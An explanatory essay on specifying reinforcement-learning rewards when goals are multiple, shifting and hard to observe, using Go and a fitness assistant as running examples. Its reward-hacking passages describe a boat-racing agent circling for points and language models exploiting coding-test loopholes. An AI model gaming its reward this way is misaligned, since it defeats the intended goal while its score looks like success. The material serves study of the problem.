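# Reward specification outside games: defining reinforcement learning objectives when goals are multiple, shifting and hard to observe

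## What a reward function is, and why games are the easy case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to score higher later. Reward specification means defining how that score is calculated. For a board game, this takes one line of code because the rules already determine who wins. In medicine, driving, recommendation or office work, no rules determine the score, so someone has to define it from aims that are vague, compete with each other and shift over time.

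Most researchers in reinforcement learning take the reward as given and study how to increase it efficiently. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, treats the source of the reward as a separate problem and argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if a person must first define a reward for every new environment.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

Researchers call the learner the *agent* and everything outside it the *environment*. For a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, the environment consists of the board, the rules and the opponent. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, and an *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives. In Go the two are nearly the same. In driving they often differ. For example, a child behind a parked van is part of the state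 but does not appear in the car's camera images.

An *action* is whatever the agent can choose at one step, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a complete example, a Go program called QZero. Its observation is the 19-by-19 board in six layers, which record the black stones, the white stones, whose turn it is, which moves are illegal, whether the last move was a pass and whether the game is over. It has 362 actions, one for each of the 361 intersections and one for passing, and its policy gives each a probability.

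The *reward* is the number that reaches the agent after a step, and the *reward function* is the rule that produces it. A robot that collects empty cans might get 1 for each can and 0 for every other step. Since a good action may pay off late, training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, usually with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{n \ge 1} \gamma^{\,n-1} R_{t+n}$$

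Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, $R_{t+2}$ is the one after that, and so on. The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 0, 0 and 10 over the next three steps give a return of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

The *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its policy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, which serves as the value function. If the only outcomes are a win, worth +1, and a loss, worth −1, an estimate of 0.6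 means an 80 percent chance of winning. The agent learns to make this forecast from the rewards it has received, whereas the reward function itself comes from outside the agent.

Many training algorithms run the current policy, compare the return that followed each action with the average, and change the policy so that actions followed by above-average returns become more likely. The designer's purpose affects this process only through the reward function.

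### The reward used for Go

Mathewson summarizes the reward for AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 at every other step. Capturing stones earns no reward by itself. If it did, an agent could learn to capture them and still lose the game. AlphaZero kept this scheme and added a reward of 0 for a draw, which was enough to extend it to chess and shogi.

Such a short rule works because of four features of Go. The players have only one goal, so nobody has to decide how to trade one goal off against another. That goal stays the same throughout training. The program can observe exactly whether it has reached the goal, because everything that decides the winner is on the board. And a mistake in a simulated game harms nobody and wastes only a little computing time. AlphaZero began with random moves and played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours on 5,000 specialised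 chips.

Observing the result of a Go game exactly did take some preparation. Human rule sets disagree in rare edge cases, as Mathewson points out, and computer Go relies on the Tromp-Taylor rules, which assign a computable score to any game. Each side counts its stones and the empty points they surround, and White receives a few extra points for moving second (7.5 in QZero's case). Once someone had written these rules down, they settled who won any game.

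Small additions to such a reward can alter the goal, and QZero happens to supply a worked case. Liu and Wang noticed that earlier Go programs stop fighting for points once the result is hard to reverse, which human players do not do. To encourage livelier play they made the final reward depend on the margin:

$$r = \operatorname{sign}(\text{score}) \cdot \bigl(5 + 2\log_{10}(1 + |\text{score}|)\bigr)$$

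The score is the agent's final lead in points, after compensation. A win by 1.5 points earns a reward of about 5.8, a win by 31.5 points about 8.0, and a loss by half a point about −5.4. If the agent can choose between a certain win by 1.5 points and an attack that ends in either the large win or the narrow loss, the attack has the higher expected reward whenever it succeeds more than about 83 percent of the time. Under the plain +1 and −1, no such attack is worth trying, because any chance of losing lowers the expected reward. Liu and Wang presumably did not intend to build an agent that risks won games for a larger margin, and the effect may be slight in practice. Still, their formula lets a larger margin make up for a higher risk of losing, which the rules of Go do not.

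The easy case is somewhat wider than games. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system, writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a proof-checking program decides whether each one is correct. The goal of a correct proof is also single, fixed and exactly observable, and a failed proof harms nobody. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led much of this work, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, contrast closed problems with "singular, precisely defined rewards" with open-ended ones that have "a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards". They observe that agents like AlphaZero did not make the leap from the first kind to the second.

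### A fitness assistant

Silver and Sutton give an example from outside games, in which a user asks a fitness assistant to make them healthier this year. This agent can see the user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and can read the user's comments. Each day it can suggest a walk, an earlier bedtime or a rest, or leave the user alone. Silver and Sutton suggest using some function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps as the reward, and having a further learning process adjust that function based on the user's feedback.

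Systems like this are close to use. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes the design of a trial in which 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients will each wear a Fitbit activity tracker and take part for about 36 weeks. Reinforcement learning will tailor activity suggestions for roughly half of them.

The request to be healthier contains several goals, and they conflict. A run at five in the morning adds steps but takes away an hour of sleep. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) distinguishes, among other types of user, those who walk at least 10,000 steps a day on less than seven hours' sleep and those who sleep seven to nine hours but walk fewer than 5,000 steps. Which group ranks higher depends on whether the reward is based on steps or sleep. Both measurements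 can be correct without settling which group is doing better.

Users also change their minds. Someone who wanted to lose weight in January may be training for a race by April and recovering from a knee injury in June. Some changes have no such explanation, since people, as Mathewson remarks, sometimes disagree with themselves from one day to the next. A reward function fixed in January still rewards weight loss in June. The Go program doesn't have this problem because the definition of winning stays the same throughout its training.

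Health is also hard to observe, because no sensor measures it directly. A wristband measures pulse and movement, from which software estimates sleep, but it does not measure the condition of the user's arteries, their mood or any illness they may have in twenty years. The cardiac trial supplements its Fitbit data with questionnaires, including a short one on how useful patients find the programme. These add information that a wristband cannot collect, but the answers are still only indirect evidence of health. Health also has no end point at which a final score could be counted, as it could in a game.

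Even to define "this year", the designer has to choose a discount factor $\gamma$, which determines how much the end of the year matters. If the assistant acts once a day and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward that arrives 365 days from now has under 3 percent of the weight of the same reward tomorrow. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it has about 69 percent. Although the two values look similar, an agent trained with the lower one has little reason to accept a dull month of rest for the sake of a healthy knee in December. The choice hardly arises in Go, where Liu and Wang set $\gamma$ to 1 and the return is the result of the game.

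Finally, the assistant acts on a real person, which limits both how much it can try and what it can try. Its counterpart in the cardiac trial will have at most about 75 patients for 36 weeks, or 2,700 patient-weeks. At its average speed, AlphaZero played more games than that in a minute. During the patients' first week after the baseline period, a coin flip decides the activity suggestions, and more randomness than that would probably be unacceptable for people recovering from heart trouble. An agent that began as AlphaZero did, choosing randomly from all possible actions, would eventually make dangerous recommendations, such as telling someone with chest pain to sprint.

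Physicists have run into the same limit. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel discussion in which Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, said that reinforcement learning works well where experiments are very fast and essentially free, but that even harmless experiments on a physical system take time and money. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, another physicist on the panel, cited the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. An agent could in principle learn to control them from experience, but one error would send the beam into the wall and melt the pipe. Silver, who was also there, recommended reinforcement learning for areas where mistakes are small and the agent can learn from them to avoid large ones. Fitness advice may well be such an area for most users on most days.

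A simulated user would remove the danger, but its designer would have to specify how a year of sleep, exercise and advice changes a particular body, and much of this is unknown. Go can be simulated perfectly because its rules fully determine the result of every move.

### Goal, reward and learned behaviour

Discussions of what an agent "wants" often conflate three things that can differ. The *intended goal* is what the designer or user hopes for, whether or not anyone can write it down. In this case, it is a healthier user. The reward function is the rule that represents this goal during training. Outside the easy cases, it usually relies on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity, such as daily steps, used in place of the goal. The learned behaviour is what the trained policy does, including any aim it seems to pursue in situations that training never covered.

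An agent can earn a high reward without pursuing the intended goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

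This is *reward hacking*, in which the agent gets high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal. DeepMind (2020) discusses the same boat under the name specification gaming. The learning algorithm worked as designed, and anyone who watched only the score would have recorded a success. Coast Runners is also a game, with an exact score and a simulator that takes little compute, so a reward is not safe just because it comes from a game. Go is easy because its reward and its goal are the same. The score in Coast Runners was what OpenAI calls an imperfect but easily measured proxy, as a step count would be in the fitness assistant.

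Much of the research on this problem now uses language models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they had expected to elicit reward hacking through reinforcement learning, and models differed in how readily exploiting one problem led them to exploit others. A given agent may therefore fail to find a loophole in its reward.

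An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour when the reward function is correct. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in a platform game, and the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the end of the level anyway. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so training did not favour either aim. The fitness assistant could fail in the same way. If every user in its training data got healthier by exercising more, it might learn to urge exercise on everyone, including the user with the bad knee, even though its reward function scores that user's decline correctly.

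The two failures need different fixes. More training on the Coast Runners score would only make the boat circle more efficiently, so the designer has to change the reward. In the coin game, the reward can stay the same, but the agent needs to train on levels with the coin in other places.

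## Expressing several goals as one number

The fitness assistant's user wants more exercise, better sleep and a knee that stays healthy, but the assistant's learning algorithm can maximise only one number. Someone has to combine the goals into that number, and it is not obvious that this is always possible. Richard Sutton conjectured in 2004 that it is. According to his *reward hypothesis*, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, or scalar, that the agent receives at each step.

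### Which goals a reward can express

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove which goals the conjecture covers, rather than confirming or refuting it. They define a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. Nobody can be sure how a year of coaching will turn out, so the preferences must also cover gambles between histories.

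Four of the conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. *Completeness* requires that, for any two gambles, the user prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who has no idea how to compare better sleep with better fitness breaks this condition, because being indifferent means judging the two equally good. *Transitivity* requires a user who prefers running to swimming and swimming to cycling to prefer running to cycling. *Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third outcome, at the same odds, doesn't change which one the user prefers. If they prefer running to swimming, they must also prefer a coin toss between running and rest to a coin toss between swimming and rest. *Continuity* requires that if running is best, swimming second and injury worst, some gamble between running and injury is exactly as good as swimming.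 A user who would refuse any chance of injury, however small, breaks this condition.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when each history $h$ can be assigned a number $u(h)$, its *utility*, such that the user always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A reinforcement learning agent needs a number for each step rather than each history, so the designer can set each day's reward to the change in utility over that day. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened since January, while most algorithms assume a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

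For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a condition on time. Take two possible futures, $A$ and $B$, and put the same day $t$ in front of both. The strength of the preference between them may shrink, but only by a factor that depends on the day and not on the futures:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward $r$ satisfies $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. This is the return from the previous section, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

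Ordinary exercise advice can violate the condition on time. After a hard session, a rest day is better than another hard session, but after a rest day, the hard session is better. The first day's activity therefore reverses the order of the two futures, and multiplying their values by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do that.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues consider a designer who must convey a task to a learner through rewards alone. They study three kinds of task and prove that each includes cases no Markov reward can convey. The first is a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable. The second is a ranking of policies from better to worse that leaves some pairs unranked. The third is a ranking of trajectories, which are particular runs of states and actions, as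 in "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty".

For example, suppose a user is happy with a running programme or a swimming programme, but wants the same sport on weekdays and at weekends. The assistant has two states, weekday and weekend, which alternate, and two actions, "run" and "swim". The acceptable policies are to run in both states or to swim in both. If both policies are optimal, then running and swimming are both optimal actions in each state. But any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so running on weekdays and swimming at weekends must be optimal too, which the user did not want.

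Letting the two acceptable policies differ slightly in value does not help either. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards for running and swimming on weekdays, and $c$ and $d$ the rewards for running and swimming at weekends. Over one cycle, the acceptable policies earn $a + c$ and $b + d$, and the mixed ones earn $a + d$ and $b + c$. Each pair adds up to $a + b + c + d$, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the mixed ones, whatever numbers Alice picks. Discounting multiplies $c$ and $d$ by the same factor, so the same argument applies.

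Adding the earlier action to the state solves this problem. "Weekend" becomes two states, "weekend after running" and "weekend after swimming", and Alice can give a reward of 1 for repeating the sport and 0 for changing it. This adds only one state here, but in general it can greatly increase the amount of learning needed, because the agent has to learn what to do in every state it might meet. The fitness assistant chooses one of four actions each day, so remembering the last seven days multiplies the number of states by $4^7 = 16{,}384$, and remembering thirty multiplies it by more than $10^{18}$. A designer can store only the part of the past that matters, but has to know in advance which part that is.

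Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It turns each of Alice's requirements into an inequality between unknown rewards and solves the inequalities together, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and matching rewards became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although randomly drawn tasks are probably stranger than the ones people want done.

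Some goals concern what the agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever goes back. A user might want to stay fit enough to enter a race in the autumn before deciding whether to enter. If the designer knows exactly how the environment works, they can list the states from which the race is still possible and penalise all the others. The list would be wrong for a user with a different body, and compiling it requires knowledge that the agent was supposed to learn from experience.

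### Rules for combining goals

Suppose the designer has a separate reward for each goal, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on goal $i$. The simplest way to combine the goals is a *weighted sum*, $w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2 + \dots$, which the agent can maximise by training on the same weighted sum of the rewards. Researchers call any method of combining goals into one number *scalarisation*.

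A weighted sum can miss the policy that a user wants. Suppose the assistant can follow an exercise plan, a sleep plan or a balanced plan, with returns for exercise and sleep of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) respectively. If exercise has weight $w$ and sleep $1 - w$, the plans score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least one half, so either the exercise plan or the sleep plan always scores at least 5. No choice of weights selects the balanced plan, even though neither of the others beats it on both goals. Many designers tune the weights by trial and error, but here that would only switch the assistant between the exercise plan and the sleep plan.

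Other rules can select it:

| Rule | Plan selected |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with any non-negative weights | Exercise or sleep, never balanced |
| Constraint: most exercise, provided sleep is at least 4 | Balanced |
| Priority order: most exercise, with sleep to break ties | Exercise |
| Thresholds: most goals with a return of at least 3 | Balanced |
| Worst case: highest return on the less successful goal | Balanced |

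Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a rule of this kind only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. None of the other four rules in the table is, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy satisfies. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. If only the best policy mattered, a designer who already knew that policy could always write a reward for it.

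Skalse and Abate's result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of several people, but with goals in place of people. Harsanyi assumed that the group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

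Special algorithms can still pursue the other rules. The usual one for a constraint uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ that changes during training. For the constraint in the table, the agent maximises

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_{\text{exercise}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(J_{\text{sleep}}(\pi) - 4\bigr)$$

While the weight $\lambda$ is fixed, training works as it would for any weighted sum. After each round, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if sleep fell short of 4 hours and lowers it if sleep exceeded 4 hours. The designer can therefore state the requirement in meaningful units, such as hours of sleep, and let the algorithm find the weight.

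This method also has a weakness, which the same three plans illustrate. The exercise plan scores $10 - 4\lambda$, the sleep plan $6\lambda$ and the balanced plan 4. The exercise plan scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the sleep plan when it is above 1, and at 1 they tie on 6. The algorithm therefore swings between these two and never settles on the balanced plan. If it spends 60 percent of its time on exercise and 40 percent on sleep, its average return is (6, 4), which satisfies the constraint and beats the balanced plan. This is a solution only if the user cares about averages.

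Under a strict priority order, the second goal counts only when two policies tie exactly on the first, which almost never happens with measured returns. Designers commonly compromise by setting a threshold for the first goal and turning to the second once the agent has reached it, though they then have to choose the threshold instead of a weight.

### The average year and the actual year

If the assistant tosses a coin in January and follows either the exercise plan or the sleep plan all year, its average return is (5, 5), which is better than the balanced plan on both goals. But each user gets a lopsided year, either (10, 0) or (0, 10).

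Which choice is better depends on where the designer takes the average. Let $G$ be the list of returns from one run and $f$ the function that combines them into one utility, here the smaller of the two returns. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, distinguishes two criteria that researchers use:

$$\text{utility of the average: } f\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G]\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{average of the utility: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(G)\bigr]$$

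Under the utility of the average, the coin toss scores $\min(5, 5) = 5$ and the balanced plan scores 4. Under the average of the utility, the coin toss scores 0, because the smaller return is 0 whichever way the coin falls, while the balanced plan still scores 4. The two criteria always agree for a weighted sum, so the choice between them doesn't arise in standard reinforcement learning.

The average of the utility is the natural choice for the fitness assistant because a person lives through the year only once. The utility of the average makes more sense for something like a clinic's electricity budget, where a cheap day can offset a costly one.

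The distinction also determines when a longer memory can make a scalar reward work. The average of the utility is an expected utility over histories, as von Neumann and Morgenstern require. If the state includes the running totals for exercise and sleep, the designer can set each day's reward to the change in $f$, and over an undiscounted year the rewards add up to the change in $f$ from start to finish. Two running totals take far less memory than a full record of past actions.

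When $f$ is not a weighted sum, adding memory does not make it possible to express the utility of the average as a reward. Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint on averages can violate both independence and continuity. For example, a user might want the largest fitness gain with at least seven hours' sleep on average. Plan A brings a gain of 2 with seven hours' sleep, and plan B brings a gain of 5 with six hours. The user prefers A because B breaks the constraint. Plan C brings no gain but eight hours' sleep. An equal mix of A and C averages a gain of 1 and 7.5 hours, while an equal mix of B and C averages a gain of 2.5 and exactly seven hours. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the user now prefers the one with B. Mixing the same plan into both options reversed the preference, which violates independence, and no reward can reproduce that reversal, even one based on the full history.

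Ding tested how well simple learning algorithms maximise the utility of the average in Space Traders, a test problem with random outcomes and only nine deterministic policies. An agent given statistics about its earlier runs did better than the standard method but still did not always find the right policy. A method that chose among whole courses of action converged on the right policy but does not scale to larger problems.

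The same issue arises with a single goal when the user cares about risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious user may prefer the certain 5. Economists model this caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as the square root. The certain return then has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66.

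Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, a new reward on the same states and actions cannot add that caution. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant, so an agent accepts the same gambles under both. The proof considers every trajectory that any environment might allow, so a designer may find an exception in a particular environment. Adding the total so far to the state again solves the problem, because the agent's choice of gambles can then depend on how much it has already earned.

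### Tests and priorities in place of weights

Two recent methods let the designer state requirements and have the software work out the trade-offs. One, described in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026), replaces the hand-written reward with tests of whole trajectories. A *pass-fail test* checks a requirement, such as whether a robot stayed upright. An *indicative test* returns a number, such as the robot's speed, that helps the agent improve before it can pass any pass-fail tests.

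The algorithm compares trajectories in pairs. If both pass every test, they tie. Otherwise the one that passes more tests wins. If they pass equally many, the algorithm compares them test by test, starting with the test that past trajectories have failed most often, and then on the indicative results, starting with the measure that has improved least. A neural network learns to give winners higher returns than losers, and another network divides each return into rewards for single steps. The agent still maximises a scalar, without anyone having to weight the goals.

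Yu and colleagues tried this on simulated robots, repeating each experiment with 10 random seeds. In one task, a two-legged walker has to run with its torso upright (the cosine of its tilt between 0.9 and 1), at a height above 1.2 and at a speed of 8. The standard reward for this task is

$$\frac{3 \cdot \text{stand} + \text{upright}}{4} \times \frac{5 \cdot \text{move} + 1}{6}$$

Although this reward gives height three times the weight of uprightness, the agent trained on it ran upright but too low. The test-driven agent ran as fast and met both posture requirements, but it learned more slowly at first, and its posture and speed were less steady. With a different learning algorithm, PPO, the test-driven method did about as well as the standard rewards on some tasks and much worse on others.

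Counting passed tests weights each goal by the number of tests written for it. A designer can therefore double a goal's influence, perhaps without noticing, by writing two tests for it. Counting also ranks a trajectory that passes tests for steps and sleep but fails one for chest pain above one that passes only the chest-pain test. For the fitness assistant, at least, some tests would need to take priority over the total count.

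El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, let the designer write a formula with "and", "or" and priorities. They score each goal's *fulfilment* from 0 to 1 and compute "and" as a power mean:

$$x_1 \text{ and } x_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } x_n \;=\; \sqrt[p]{\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}}, \qquad p \le 0$$

With $p = 1$ this formula is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the lowest score counts for more, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$ only the lowest counts. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean. Dividing the three plans' scores by 10 gives fulfilments of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Their geometric means are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the balanced plan ranks highest.

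To give a goal lower priority, the designer adds an offset that makes it look more fulfilled than it is. With an offset of 0.5, a fulfilment of 0.4 counts as $(0.4 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.6$, so the agent works on the other goals first. El Mabsout and colleagues also prove a minimum for each goal, given the combined score $y$:

$$\min_i x_i \ \ge\ \bigl(n(y^p - 1) + 1\bigr)^{1/p}$$

The paper gives 0.38 as the guaranteed minimum for two goals with $p = -2$ and a combined score of 0.9, but its formula yields about 0.825, a much stronger guarantee.

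Their agent reached the target score in a simulated moon landing after 20,000 steps, against 36,000 for the best competing algorithm. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, it took 27,400 steps against 66,600. Hopper's standard reward gives 1 point per step for staying up, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Without the logic, agents often scored about 1,000 by standing still. The formula requires every part of the leg to move forward, so standing still scored almost zero. After 48,000 steps, agents trained with the formula averaged 2,289 on the standard reward, while those trained without it averaged 750, even though only the agents without the formula had trained on something like the standard reward.

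After long training, the method performed worse than its competitors. It also combines the expected return for each goal, so when outcomes are random it can give a high score to a policy whose individual runs serve some goals and neglect others. This could matter a good deal if a run is a year of a user's life, though it matters little for a hopping robot.

### Several rewards for one language model

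Developers now train language models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for answering correctly, following the required format and keeping the response short. The reward function can evaluate each answer as a complete run, so the limits on Markov rewards matter less here. The problem is how the training algorithm processes the sum of these rewards.

GRPO, a popular algorithm, generates a group of answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. The result is called the *advantage*, and it determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, gives an example with two rewards that are each 0 or 1 and are added together. If one answer earns a total of 0 and the other earns 1, the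 advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. They are the same if the second answer earns both rewards, for a total of 2, so the algorithm loses the difference between meeting one goal and meeting both.

GDPO applies the subtraction and division to each reward separately and then adds the results. An answer that is better on both goals now gets an advantage of 1.41, twice that of an answer that is better on one. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, accuracy was up to 6.3 percent higher than with GRPO for one small model and up to 2.3 percent higher for another, and more of the responses stayed short.

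Separate scaling can also erase a priority that the designer intended. In one of Nvidia's experiments, correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. Suppose one answer scores 3 for correctness and 0 for format, and another scores −3 and 1. Their sums are 3 and −2, so GRPO gives the correct answer the higher advantage. After separate scaling, each answer has an advantage of 0.71 on one goal and −0.71 on the other. With equal weights these cancel, so the model would learn nothing from this pair, and the designer would have to restore the priority some other way.

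Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than the others, the model often optimizes for it regardless of the weights. Making the easy reward conditional worked more reliably. For example, a short answer might get its bonus only if it is correct. This rule is a priority order with a threshold, but because it applies to each answer separately, the objective is still an expected utility and can be written as an ordinary scalar reward.

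Other work in 2026 deals with the same imbalance. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) describes a format reward that reached its maximum early in training and diluted the influence of accuracy, and it also scales each reward separately. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight towards goals on which the model can still improve. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards, since some tend to rise together and others to trade off. In all of these methods, the effective weights depend on the model's current performance, so the designer's original weights are a poor guide to which goals training is prioritizing.

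### Whether a scalar reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. Readers often confuse this claim with Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express every goal. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception, memory and planning. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames while being rewarded only for winning.

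"Reward is enough" (Silver et al., 2021) argues that scalar rewards are general enough to express several goals, because they can represent weighted combinations of objectives and various attitudes to risk. The paper treats multi-objective learning as a set of special cases whose solutions usually don't carry over to other problems.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse that argument in *Scalar reward is not enough*. An agent that can handle a list of rewards of any length can also handle a scalar, which is a list with one entry, but not the reverse. They point out that weighted sums miss policies like the balanced plan and that no scalar can represent a strict priority order. They also draw on biology, noting that animals have separate drives for food, water, company and avoiding pain, and that the value the brain assigns to food rises with hunger.

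The mathematical objections are correct for weighted sums. They have less force against Silver and colleagues' broader definition, in which the environment may depend on the whole history. A reward from such an environment can express caution or a preference for a balanced year, but not constraints on averages or strict priorities. The biological evidence is weaker, because a single reward can also be larger for food when the agent is hungry. Animals evolved separate drives, but an engineer might solve the problem differently.

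The pebble example is discouraging for anyone who has to write a reward, because if intelligence may emerge under almost any reward, as Silver and colleagues suggest, a highly capable agent could emerge from one that nobody would endorse. Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They note that Silver's paper offers no guidance on which reward would suit people. Lecture slides from McGill University, also entitled *Reward is Enough*, cite Abel and colleagues for the claim that the right reward function is surprisingly easy to find under certain circumstances. But the algorithm needs a complete description of how the environment responds to every action, and either Alice's full list of acceptable policies or her ranking. The designer of a fitness assistant has no such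 description, list or ranking.

Vamplew and colleagues' best practical argument is that separate objectives help an agent adapt to change and explain its choices. An assistant that keeps separate forecasts for exercise, sleep and injury can re-rank the plans it already knows as soon as the user's priorities shift. It can also tell the user how much sleep they would lose under a plan, and ask for help when it meets a trade-off unlike any it has seen. An agent that has only received the sum has no such breakdown. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that separate objectives do not guarantee control over a system more intelligent than its overseers. Separating objectives also does not correct one that measures the wrong thing. If the wristband counts an hour of lying awake as sleep, the sleep forecast will be wrong under every rule for combining it with the others.

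## Choosing what to measure when the goal cannot be observed

A designer who has decided how to combine exercise, sleep and injury still has to decide how to measure them. A coach can read each of the fitness assistant's suggestions in advance and score how good it looks. The wristband can record what happens afterwards, such as a lower resting heart rate. Or the assistant can learn from behaviour that the user never meant as a rating, such as dismissing a notification after one second. All three measure health only indirectly, and they fail in different circumstances.

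### Judging advice or measuring its results

Silver and Sutton call the coach's score *human prejudgement*, because the coach rates the action without seeing its consequences. A *grounded reward* instead comes from what happened in the world after the action. They object to prejudgement mainly because it usually limits performance, since the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater does not appreciate. Suppose a coach gives a plan of long runs 8 points and a plan of short, intense sessions 5, although the second plan would help this user more. Training on the coach's scores pushes the assistant towards long runs however many users it advises, because the scores do not depend on the results. A reward based on fitness after three months could reveal the mistake.

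How much human judgement limits an agent depends on the task. People often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so an agent can outperform its judge to some extent. The limit is most serious where experts misjudge what will work. AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. If a panel of professionals had scored every move by the standards of the time, training on their scores might well have eliminated some of those strategies.

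People can still provide grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton include a user's report of how tired they feel after exercise, or of whether a cake tasted good, because it describes a consequence. The coach could also give a grounded reward by examining the user after three months instead of rating the plan in January.

The most obvious drawback of waiting for consequences is delay. By the time a heart rate changes, the assistant has made dozens of other suggestions, any of which may have caused the change. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world trials take time, and suggest that this may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

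Measurements are also noisy. Suppose a user's resting heart rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute, and one programme lowers it by 1 beat per minute more than another. After $n$ days on each programme, the standard error of the difference is $3\sqrt{2/n}$. The difference reaches two standard errors only when $n = 72$, so the assistant could compare about five programmes in a year. This optimistically assumes that the days are independent and that each programme works immediately.

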